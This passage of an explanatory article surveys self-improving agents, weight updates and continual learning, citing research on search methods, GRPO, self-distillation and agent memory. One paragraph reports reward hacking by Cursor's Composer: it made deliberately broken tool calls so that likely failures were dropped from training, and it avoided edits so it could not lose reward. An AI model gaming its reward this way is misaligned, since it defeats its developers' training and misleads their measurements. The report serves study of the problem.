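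*Beneath the Surface* reports a broader check, which applied four search methods to two agents on two benchmarks. Each of the 16 winning agents then attempted every task eight more times. Eleven had a higher average pass rate than the agent they started from, and five had a lower one. Every winner failed all eight attempts at some tasks that its starting agent had passed at least once. Some of these failures are due to chance, since an agent that passes a task one time in ten will often fail it eight times in a row.

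If the score measures the wrong thing, a longer search can also make the true result worse. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents wrote solutions to a genomics problem, and the solution that scored highest on an imperfect stand-in for the real benchmark was chosen. As the pool of solutions grew, the chosen solution's score on the real benchmark fell, because a larger pool was more likely to include a faulty solution that scored very well on the stand-in. A second pool without such solutions showed no decline.

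### Choosing which agent to build on

Even an accurate score may not show which agent will have the best descendants. An edit that gives an agent a clear record of its own failures might not raise its score immediately, but could improve its next ten edits. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this on two systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, by comparing the measures used to choose parents with the best score that any descendant later reached. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as having the best-scoring agent so far make the next version. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An agent's own score is therefore a weak guide to how well its descendants will do, though noise in the scores must explain some of the weakness.

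The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up the tests they have passed and failed:

$$\text{clade score} = \frac{\text{passes in the clade}}{\text{passes in the clade} + \text{failures in the clade}}$$

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests and its two children pass 25 and 24. Agent B passes only 24, but its children pass 30 and 32. Pooling each agent's results with its children's gives A a clade score of 79 out of 150, or 53%, and B a score of 86 out of 150, or 57%, so the search is more likely to build on B. Pooling also makes the estimate less noisy. The estimate's correlation with the best later score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when agents with more tests counted for more, and 0.51 and 0.87 without that weighting.

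The system also tests agents one task at a time and decides after each test whether to continue, test a different agent or create a new one. It can therefore stop testing a child agent that fails its first nine tasks, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine would finish the batch.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, with the same starting agent and 800 tests each. The difference is two tasks and could easily be luck. The saving in computer time is more convincing, at 517 processor-hours against 1,231, although part of it comes from running more of the work in parallel. Wang and colleagues also prove that a search that knew the true potential of every clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs uses no resources, and it does not establish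 how well the estimated score performs.

*Beneath the Surface* also tested four pools of four agents using GPT-5.4. Each agent produced three new variants, and in no pool did the highest-scoring agent give the largest average gain. That measure is somewhat unfair to high scorers, which have less room to improve and may owe part of their score to luck. Existing rules for choosing parents picked the most productive agent more often than chance on the command-line tasks and less often than chance on the banking tasks.

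### Letting the agent edit the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at improving itself only indirectly. Its agents modify themselves by writing code, so getting better at coding tasks can also make them better at modifying themselves. This benefit does not extend beyond programming, because an agent that gets better at reviewing papers does not get better at changing its own program. The step for choosing what to improve also stays as the researchers wrote it.

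*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits both the task agent and itself. At the start, the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code. It can see earlier variants and their results, and it can change its own prompts, tools, memory and control code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Gödel Agent (2025) as a system whose improvement procedure is editable in the same way.

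Zhang and colleagues ran their system on two jobs at once. One was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. The other was to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements while it learns. Median scores on test tasks were:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0% | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0% | 0.0 |
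| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 59.0% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 71.0% | 0.372 |

The scores of zero for paper decisions exaggerate the contrast. The starting agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the correct format. The difference between hyperagents and the version that people had adapted by hand could be due to chance, so an agent that edits its own improver did about as well as one with an improver that experts had redesigned for the job.

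Zhang and colleagues also tested the improver separately. They took meta agents from these runs, stopped them from changing further, and gave each 50 rounds to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Starting from a basic task agent, these meta agents produced graders with a median accuracy of 62%. The original meta agent reached 0%, and carrying over only the old task agent gave 10%. Useful additions to the meta agents included a record of every version's scores and a memory of which changes had worked. One entry described a correction that had gone too far, leaving the agent accepting 94% of papers.

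This is good evidence that an improver can get better in a way that carries over to another job, but it shows less about how far that can go. The mathematics agent started at zero because of its answer format, so a meta agent that reliably detected this already had a large advantage. When systems could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, those with a transferred start reached 64% and those without one reached 61%, a difference that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

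Other systems change different parts of the search. *Beneath the Surface* describes a workflow that analyzes records of finished searches and revises how the next search chooses parents, diagnoses failures, makes edits and accepts them. One revision accepts a variant that only equals its parent's score if the variant costs less to run. The revised method had the highest average pass rate in all four settings, but it led the best earlier method by only 0.9 to 1.6 points, and the revisions drew on earlier searches over the same benchmarks. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) changes the practice tasks along with the agents, which write formal proofs. It measures progress on 244 fixed problems outside the search to keep the results comparable.

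### The objection that this is automated tuning

A sceptic could call all of this automated tuning. Engineers have long let software try many settings and keep the best, and nobody says that the product improved itself. Here too, people fixed a great deal in advance:

| System | What the search can change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompts | Model, control code, tasks, scoring, choice of candidates |
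| Darwin Gödel Machine | Prompts, tools and control code | Model, tasks, scoring, diagnosis step, choice of parent |
| Hyperagents | The same, and the procedure for making edits | Model, tasks, scoring, number of rounds, choice of parent |

The objection is right that people set the goal. In the main experiments, none of these systems could decide that its benchmark was poor and look for another. But ordinary tuning adjusts settings that an engineer has listed, while these agents wrote tools and routines that nobody had specified. The objection also implies that the gains may be worth little outside the chosen benchmark, which experiments can test.

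Some gains carry over to other models, benchmarks and programming languages. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine found on SWE-bench ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The same design scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against the starting agent's 14.2%. The best agent from a search that used only Python tasks did about as well in other languages as the best agent from a search that used all of them. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six benchmarks from 53.0% to 62.0%. Prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2%.

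The gains do not always transfer, though. The Polyglot winner, developed with o3-mini, scored only about one point higher than the starting agent when either of two Claude models was used instead. This is probably because an edit helps another model only if that model has the same weakness. Crude file-editing tools held back every model on SWE-bench, while some of the Polyglot edits may have fixed habits peculiar to o3-mini. In *Beneath the Surface*, only 7 of the 16 winners had a higher average pass rate than their starting agents on a different but similar benchmark. In several cases, then, the gains extend beyond the benchmark used in the search, but a high search score is weak evidence that they will.

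Agents designed by other agents also often fail to beat human-designed ones. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), agents built other agents for reasoning tasks, and 5 of 39 set-ups beat the average of the human-built baseline. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) found that the gains rarely justified the extra cost. Whether the search for a better agent is worth its cost depends partly on how much the finished agent will be used. One search in *Beneath the Surface* cost $853 and produced an agent that was better at command-line tasks and about 14 cents cheaper per attempt, a saving that would cover the cost of the search after about 6,200 attempts. But of the 11 winning agents with a higher pass rate, 8 cost more to run than the agents they replaced.

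## Changing the model's weights from experience

Some abilities are hard to add through instructions and tools, which may be why reinforcement learning beat GEPA's prompts on competition mathematics. Retraining can build an ability into the model, so the agent doesn't have to find a note and follow it. But retraining takes many more attempts than writing a note, and it can damage unrelated abilities.

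### Training on successful attempts

The simplest way to turn outcomes into training is to keep the attempts that worked:

1. The model attempts many tasks, several times each.
2. A verifier judges the attempts, and the software throws away the failures.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the attempts that remain.
4. The retrained model attempts more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

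In STaR, a method from 2022, a model answered questions and wrote out its reasoning, then trained on the reasoning that had led to correct answers.

Step 3 is ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. A model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the examples. Only attempts the verifier accepted become examples, so the model learns nothing from its failures. It learns everything in an accepted attempt, including detours and lucky guesses, even if the verifier accepted the attempt by mistake.

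### Reinforcement learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, compares several attempts at the same task with each other. Suppose a coding agent attempts a task eight times, and two attempts pass the tests. Each success gets a reward *r* of 1 and each failure a reward of 0. The software then computes an advantage for each attempt, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

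$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so

$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1-0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write as

$$L = -\,A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

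averaged over the attempts. Here *x* is the task, *y* is the attempt, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model produces that attempt. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With one success in eight instead of two, the success would get +2.65, so rare successes count for more.

If all eight attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, this happens in 92% of groups. Training therefore needs either tasks the model can already solve sometimes or many attempts per task. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), puts the number at hundreds to thousands per task.

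GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. In the earlier example about the Spanish branch, the agent opened the report for the wrong year, then found the right table and added up the right rows. GRPO would make all of these steps less likely, including the good ones. If another attempt succeeded despite a pointless search, it would make that search more likely.

These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts. A habit that appears in one of the two successes and three of the six failures gets 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero, which is right for a habit that makes no difference. One that appears in both successes and only two failures gets about +2.3. But in a group of eight, a useless habit can easily show that pattern by chance. An attempt with 300 steps contains more such coincidences than one with 10, so long tasks need more attempts, and each attempt costs more to run.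 An agent doing ordinary work usually does a task only once, so it has no group of attempts to compare.

### Why deployed models are usually frozen

AI companies normally do this training before they release a model and then leave the weights unchanged, partly because further training can make the model forget what it learned earlier. A model's abilities share the same weights, so training on one task changes how it handles others. Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples in with the new ones. However, this makes each update larger.

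Separate weights for each customer would also be expensive to store and run. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this cheaper by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it trains two narrow tables whose product has the same size as *W*:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *B* is 4,096 by 32 and *A* is 32 by 4,096, together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in *W*. An adapter this small is better suited to making modest changes to a model than to teaching it large new skills.

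Privacy is a further obstacle. A company can keep notes about a customer in that customer's own folder, but if it trains a shared model on the customer's emails, the model may later repeat a detail from them to someone else. Hostile users could also exploit a model that learned from every conversation. Transformer gives the example of people teaching it to be racist.

Each change to the weights can also make earlier test results outdated. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that past safety tests may not be valid for a model that keeps learning. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) similarly points out that many methods for aligning models assume a single model that stays the same.

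Undoing a mistake is harder too. A person can delete a bad entry from a playbook, but a wrong lesson in the weights isn't stored separately, so it can't be deleted on its own. The developer can restore an older copy of the model, but this also discards everything useful the model learned afterwards. Removing an adapter has the same drawback on a smaller scale.

### A model that writes its own training data

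In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide what to train on. In the main experiment with their system, SEAL, Qwen2.5 7B reads an encyclopedia-style passage and writes a list of its implications. The software trains an adapter on the passage and the list, then tests the model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage.

The model also learns to write better lists. It writes five lists for each of 50 passages, and the software finds which list leads to the most correct answers. The model then trains on the 50 winners, so it becomes more likely to write lists of that kind. The model is again training on its successful attempts, but here an attempt succeeds if it makes good training material. Zweiger and colleagues had tried GRPO, but it was unstable here.

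After two rounds, they tested the model on new passages, training it on one passage at a time or on 200 together:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passages alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and lists by the original model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passages and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passages and lists by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

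Training on the passages alone hardly helped. A model seems to learn a fact much more easily when it is restated in several ways. SEAL's lists worked slightly better than those written by a much larger model.

In a second experiment, a small Llama model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose. The test used only eight puzzles, all picked because a known training method could solve them.

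Zweiger and colleagues then had the model learn eight passages one after another and retested it on the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on earlier passages fell gradually but never collapsed. They had not designed SEAL to prevent forgetting, so this result is a baseline for later methods. Still, an agent at work might need thousands of updates.

SEAL also needs questions with known answers to tell which lists work. Checking one list takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and testing a model, and a full round took about six hours on two high-end processors.

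### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much models forget under supervised training and under GRPO. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They used dozens of training settings, then measured the new skill and a range of older ones. With GRPO, the models learned the new task and kept nearly all their older abilities. With supervised training, they reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

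The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and the original model gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and a wrong answer 10%. GRPO rewards A and B equally, so the trained model might give A 66%, B 33% and a wrong answer 1%, for a divergence of 0.14. Supervised training on examples that always use B might produce a model that gives A 1%, B 98% and a wrong answer 1%, for a divergence of 2.33. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the second has changed much more from the original.

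This measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network that learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and 71% in the language models. To test the cause in the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would require the least change to the model. Supervised training on those labels led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from staying close to the original model, which it does because it trains on answers the model already gives.

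If the model never produces a right answer, reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO have nothing to reinforce. A supervised example can still show the model something new.

### Learning several things in turn

Continual learning means gaining new knowledge or skills over time without losing useful old ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, combine expert examples with the gentler changes of reinforcement learning. In their method, the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a question and an expert's answer to it, while the student gets only the question and writes its own answer. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

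This works if the model can make good use of an example in its context. On a set of tool-use tasks, Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time when given an expert's answer to the same task. The teacher also diverged less from the original model (0.68) than a model trained directly on the examples did (1.26).

A model trained by self-distillation on tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary supervised training, each skill declined as soon as the next stage began. This is among the strongest results for large models, but the sequence included only three skills, and experts supplied the answers.

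*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces SDPO, a method that removes the need for experts. SDPO shows the teacher one of the model's own successful attempts or, if none succeeded, the feedback on a failed one. On programming tasks, it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO.

Preserving old knowledge is not always the right aim, though. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3 8B. After learning three unrelated subjects, only a version of self-distillation that uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher finished at or above its starting level on all of them. GEPA, another of the methods, improved greatly on financial questions but lost nearly all of that gain while learning biology.

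The results were different when the models had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Self-distillation learned the new facts poorly, and its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A teacher from the previous stage still gives the outdated facts, so learning from it moves the student back towards them. GRPO did best among the methods that change weights, because it learned some of the new facts without losing the others. But it got worse at predicting share prices from company reports, where the outcomes were mostly noise. A deployed agent meets all three kinds of change, and often it isn't clear which kind it is dealing with.

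Other researchers are redesigning the model itself. In Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, some weights change quickly to take in new information while others change slowly to preserve earlier learning. The publication Transformer reports that HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests did not check whether it could learn new skills in realistic work. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought HOPE was probably just forgetting a little less.

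### Retraining from users' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, retrains its model Composer on what happens when people use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version.
2. Its software turns users' reactions into rewards.
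3. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, the company releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. Edits by the retrained model remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and Cursor's own account gives no margins of error, but they show that a company can retrain a widely used model several times a day without starting from scratch.

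Speed matters because reactions to one version are a poor guide to improving a different one. Complaints about a mistake are of little use once the model has stopped making it. With Tab, an earlier model that predicts a programmer's next edit, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update.

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. The company at first discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model began making broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training. It later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Real users may complain about such behaviour when an automatic test would miss it,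 but engineers still had to find the cause and correct it.

Composer's users all share one set of weights, which learns from an enormous number of them. If one company keeps its payment settings in an unusual file, a few reactions from its programmers will hardly affect those weights. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

### Whether agents need to change their weights

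Patel argued in June 2025 that language models cannot build up know-how on the job as an employee does. Transformer quotes him calling this a "huge huge problem". He had tried to get models to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his podcast, and found that adjusting their instructions improved their work far less than feedback improves a person's. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that companies were training models in advance to browse the web and use Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if the companies were close to building a model that learns like a human.

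He made his fullest case in 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, where he argued that reinforcement learning works well for coding because a thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Court cases and elections can't be repeated like this, so models have to learn such work from scarce real experience. They get that experience only after deployment, when their weights are frozen.

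Patel doubts that a growing context can replace changes to the model's weights. In Llama 3 70B, an older open model, each token in the context uses 320 kilobytes of working memory, so a million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes. Newer designs need less. Patel also thinks people learn partly by compressing experience into general intuitions. He compares an agent's notes to those of a saxophone student who tries the instrument, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another beginner.

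The saxophone comparison is too pessimistic for some skills. Claude Fable 5 greatly improved at chess with frozen weights by using a store of tools and notes. A program can do part of the task itself, whereas a saxophonist who gets advice still has to do all the playing.

Patel recognises that one user's sessions contain far too little data for current training methods, which is the main difficulty with his proposal. He estimates that a person encounters about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. To address this, he suggests self-distillation, with the model at the end of a long session as the teacher, or practice in simulations that the model builds. He expects that by the end of 2027 an agent may work with someone for a week and then, if the person approves, transfer what it learned into its weights.

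Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagreed with Patel in 2025. Transformer quotes his view that scaling current systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Lambert thinks the problem is more about systems than learning. An employee knows about past projects, what colleagues said about them and which ones succeeded, while a model often gets only a short request and a few files. If software collected this information and retrieved the relevant parts, a strong model with a long context could use it immediately.

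Keeping notes also has a practical advantage when better models appear every few months. A company can give an agent's notes to a new model on the day it comes out, but changes to the old model's weights do not carry over in the same way.

Others in the industry expected a solution soon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz made the weaker claim that models could transform the economy even without continual learning.

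The most direct evidence comes from Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. They gave Qwen3.5 9B a series of related tasks in each of four environments and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. One version kept records of its earlier successes in its context, another updated an adapter with GRPO, and a third did both:

| Environment | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
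|---|---|---|---|---|
| One software project | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Simulated file apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| One financial database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Context gave by far the larger gain. Adding GRPO to it raised the average by 2.2 points. Some of that gain could be chance, but GRPO also helped with each of three other ways of choosing which attempts to keep. SDPO alone scored 27.1%, slightly worse than no learning, despite its good results elsewhere.

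Training the weights also changed behaviour differently from putting past attempts in the context. Agents that relied on past attempts stopped looking up what they already knew, but they also began to skip checks they still needed. On the database tasks, they more often submitted an answer without first running a query. Adding GRPO training restored much of the checking. This fits Patel's idea that weights suit general habits, but the context handled most of the local knowledge that he thought it could not.

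The experiment favoured weight updates by having the agent make 16 attempts at a time, which GRPO could compare. An agent at work could rarely do this. But the experiment also favoured context, because each environment had only 21 to 44 similar tasks. An agent that stopped saving attempts when its allowance was full did about as well as one that kept replacing old attempts with new ones. Either a few examples were enough for these tasks, or the context had reached the limit that Patel predicts.

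Current agents with frozen weights are still far from mastering a job this way. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested them on 120 series of professional assignments, each with five levels, the later ones building on earlier work. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the series. Failing a level blocks all later ones, so its pass rate on the levels it reached was higher than 47.7%. A low score may also reflect a hard assignment rather than a failure to learn from the previous one.

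The two views differ on what happens when an agent has more experience than its context can hold. To test them, a company could give two copies of a strong model the same job for six months, with the same budget. Both would keep notes and records, but only one would have its weights updated. The company would measure what each copy had learned using new tasks from the same job, and what it had forgotten using unrelated tasks. If the frozen copy were still improving in the sixth month and kept pace with the other, Lambert's case would be much stronger. If it levelled off after a few weeks while the retrained copy kept improving and retained its older abilities, the evidence would favour Patel.

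## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks and last

An agent repairs a failure when it passes the failed task on a retry. Its learning transfers if it also does better on tasks it didn't learn from, and it retains a gain if later changes don't undo it. None of these guarantees the others. For example, an agent may learn a rule about payment settings that helps with many tasks, then overwrite it a month later.

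To measure transfer and retention, researchers can freeze the agent's memory at several points, called checkpoints, and test it on the same held-out tasks each time. If *A*ₜ is the share of these tasks that the agent passes after *t* updates, then

$$\text{transfer} = A_t - A_0, \qquad \text{loss between updates } s \text{ and } t = A_s - A_t$$

The score during the run is much harder to interpret. If an agent passes 40 of its first 100 tasks and 55 of the next 100, its lessons may have transferred, but the second hundred may also have been easier or have repeated earlier tasks. A flat score is also ambiguous, because the agent may have learned one kind of task while forgetting another.

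If a score counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, it can rise with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing. In *Hippo* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted tasks on four WebArena websites eight times each with no memory. It succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts but solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once.

An agent may pass a task on its second try by luck, so showing that a lesson repaired a failure requires comparing retries with and without the lesson. In *The Compliance Trap* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B passed 22.5% of 231 long tasks. Retrying the failed tasks without a memory raised the pass rate to 25.1%, while retrying them with helpful notes raised it to 53.7%, so luck explains little of the recovery.

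### Learning only from failures

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, measured repair and transfer separately in a deliberately harsh setting. Their agents started with an empty memory and learned only from failed attempts. In symbols:

$$S_t = \begin{cases} S_{t-1} & \text{if } y_t = 1 \\ U(S_{t-1}, \tau_t) & \text{if } y_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

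Here *S* is the stored experience, τ is the trajectory, *U* is the update procedure and *y* is the verdict, with 1 for success. Only the software running the experiment had access to the verdict, and it used successes just for the final report. The agents never saw verdicts, correct answers or expert solutions, but they could see error messages and other direct results of their actions.

The study covered three frameworks with frozen models: ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness, which keeps general strategies alongside procedures for particular kinds of task. It used ten models but did not test every model in every framework. The four environments were household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), customer service with a simulated user (τ²-Bench-Verified), four websites (WebArena-Verified) and online shopping (WebShop).

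Each model practised on tasks it had already failed three times in a row. After each update, the agent made one fresh attempt at the tasks that had led to the update, which measured repair. At checkpoints, it attempted a fixed set of held-out tasks, which measured transfer.

The agents repaired some of their failures but rarely improved on held-out tasks, and some got worse. On the four websites, agents with ReasoningBank succeeded on 3.5% to 15.4% of retries, but most finished at or below their starting score on held-out tasks. On the forum website, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded on 11.1% of its retries, but its held-out score fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. In the online shop, GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1 to 23.8 points out of 100. One exception was Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which rose from 21.6 to 32.2 in the same shop.

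Many of these individual results are noisy. The forum test had 27 held-out tasks, and agents attempted each once per checkpoint, so the fall from 55.6% to 48.1% is a difference of two tasks. Some repairs may also have succeeded by luck. The lack of transfer is more convincing because it recurred across many models, frameworks and environments.

Zhao and colleagues extended the household series to 800 tasks for three models, including the large model GLM-5.1. The agents again repaired some failures but showed no sustained gain on held-out tasks, and Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness declined further.

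### What was wrong with the lessons

Three annotators compared stored lessons with the failures behind them and looked for four kinds of error:

- **False success:** the lesson recommends something that contributed to the failure. An agent had to examine a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 of its 30 steps searching every drawer, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps. Its lesson praised the search for being systematic.
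- **Misattribution:** the lesson misses the real cause or invents one. An agent opened the shop category "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" when the user wanted "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves". Its lesson was to confirm the category by checking the page's filters, which it had already done on the wrong page.
- **Distortion:** the lesson drops a condition. In one shop, an agent must click "Back to Search" before starting a new search. The stored rule was always to click it on a results page, which would prevent the agent from opening any product.
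- **Harmful guidance:** the lesson gives an instruction that is likely to cause new failures. One told the agent to pass a customer to a human after three unsuccessful explanations, even if repairs remained to try.

The table gives the percentage of updates with each error when the agents used Evo-Harness. One update can contain several errors.

| Error | Household: Qwen3.5-27B | Household: GPT-5.6 Sol | Customer service: Qwen3.5-27B | Customer service: GPT-5.6 Sol | Shopping: Qwen3.5-27B | Shopping: GPT-5.6 Sol |
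|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 29.9 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 19.7 |
| Misattribution | 38.6 | 31.0 | 44.2 | 39.0 | 32.4 | 24.6 |
| Distortion | 31.5 | 25.7 | 34.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Harmful guidance | 36.2 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 26.8 | 36.6 | 23.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lower rate in ten of the twelve comparisons, but its lessons were still far from reliable. Qwen3.5-27B had rates between 23.9% and 53.2% with the other two frameworks.

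The rule about passing customers to a human affected at least two later conversations. In one, the agent had decided to give the customer the step-by-step instructions they asked for, but then recalled the rule and transferred them, leaving six required actions undone. In the other, the agent confused the customer by asking them to find a menu item that did not exist, then treated the confusion as a reason to transfer them. Zhao and colleagues did not rerun these conversations without the rule, so the agent might have failed anyway.

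Removing wrong lessons was not enough to make the gains carry over to new tasks. In five combinations of model, framework and environment, Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified as correct. Repair improved modestly in all five, but in four the final score on held-out tasks was no better than with no lessons. Many correct lessons were too specific to the steps and conditions of the original task.

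### What helped more than studying failures

Zhao and colleagues then relaxed the rules for Qwen3.5-27B. They showed it the verifier's feedback, which sometimes included the actions it should have taken. They also let it return to a failed task for 10 more turns to investigate before it wrote a lesson. Both changes helped a little. Allowing 20 turns instead of 10 made only a modest further difference.

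Learning from successful attempts helped much more than learning from failed ones. A successful attempt contains a whole procedure that works, while a diagnosis of a failure may identify one wrong step without showing how to do the rest of the task. Agents that learned from both also improved, but generally by less than those that learned only from successes.

This comparison is not quite fair, because the agents practised on different tasks. Those learning from successes used tasks the model had solved three times out of three, while those learning from failures used tasks it had never solved. Successes may therefore have come out ahead partly because the lessons from easier tasks are more widely useful. However, Ouyang and colleagues used a single set of tasks and also found that ReasoningBank gained more from successes than from failures.

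The failure-only experiments are much harsher than ordinary use, where a coding agent usually sees test results, succeeds at a good part of its work and can learn from all of it. They show that current methods get little from failure alone on a model's hardest tasks, but they don't rule out experience transferring to new tasks. Claude Fable 5, for example, improved at chess games it had never studied.

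*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under more ordinary conditions. It ran five methods, including ACE and ReasoningBank, with three models on 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. Agents could learn from every attempt but had to judge the outcome themselves. They attempted each task only once, so any gain had to come from experience with other tasks.

With a separate memory for each benchmark, learning raised the average score by 1.4 points compared with the same models without a memory. With one memory shared across all six benchmarks, learning added 0.8 points when the benchmarks came one after another and 0.9 when their tasks were mixed together. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.4 points on average and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 1.2, while GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with learning in all three arrangements. These gains are small enough that they could partly be due to chance.

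ACE raised scores by 2.3 points with separate memories but lowered them by 1.3 points when the tasks were mixed, probably because its playbook puts advice about every benchmark into the context. A-Mem, which retrieves only entries related to the current task, raised scores by about 2 points in both cases.

### Following a gain through later updates

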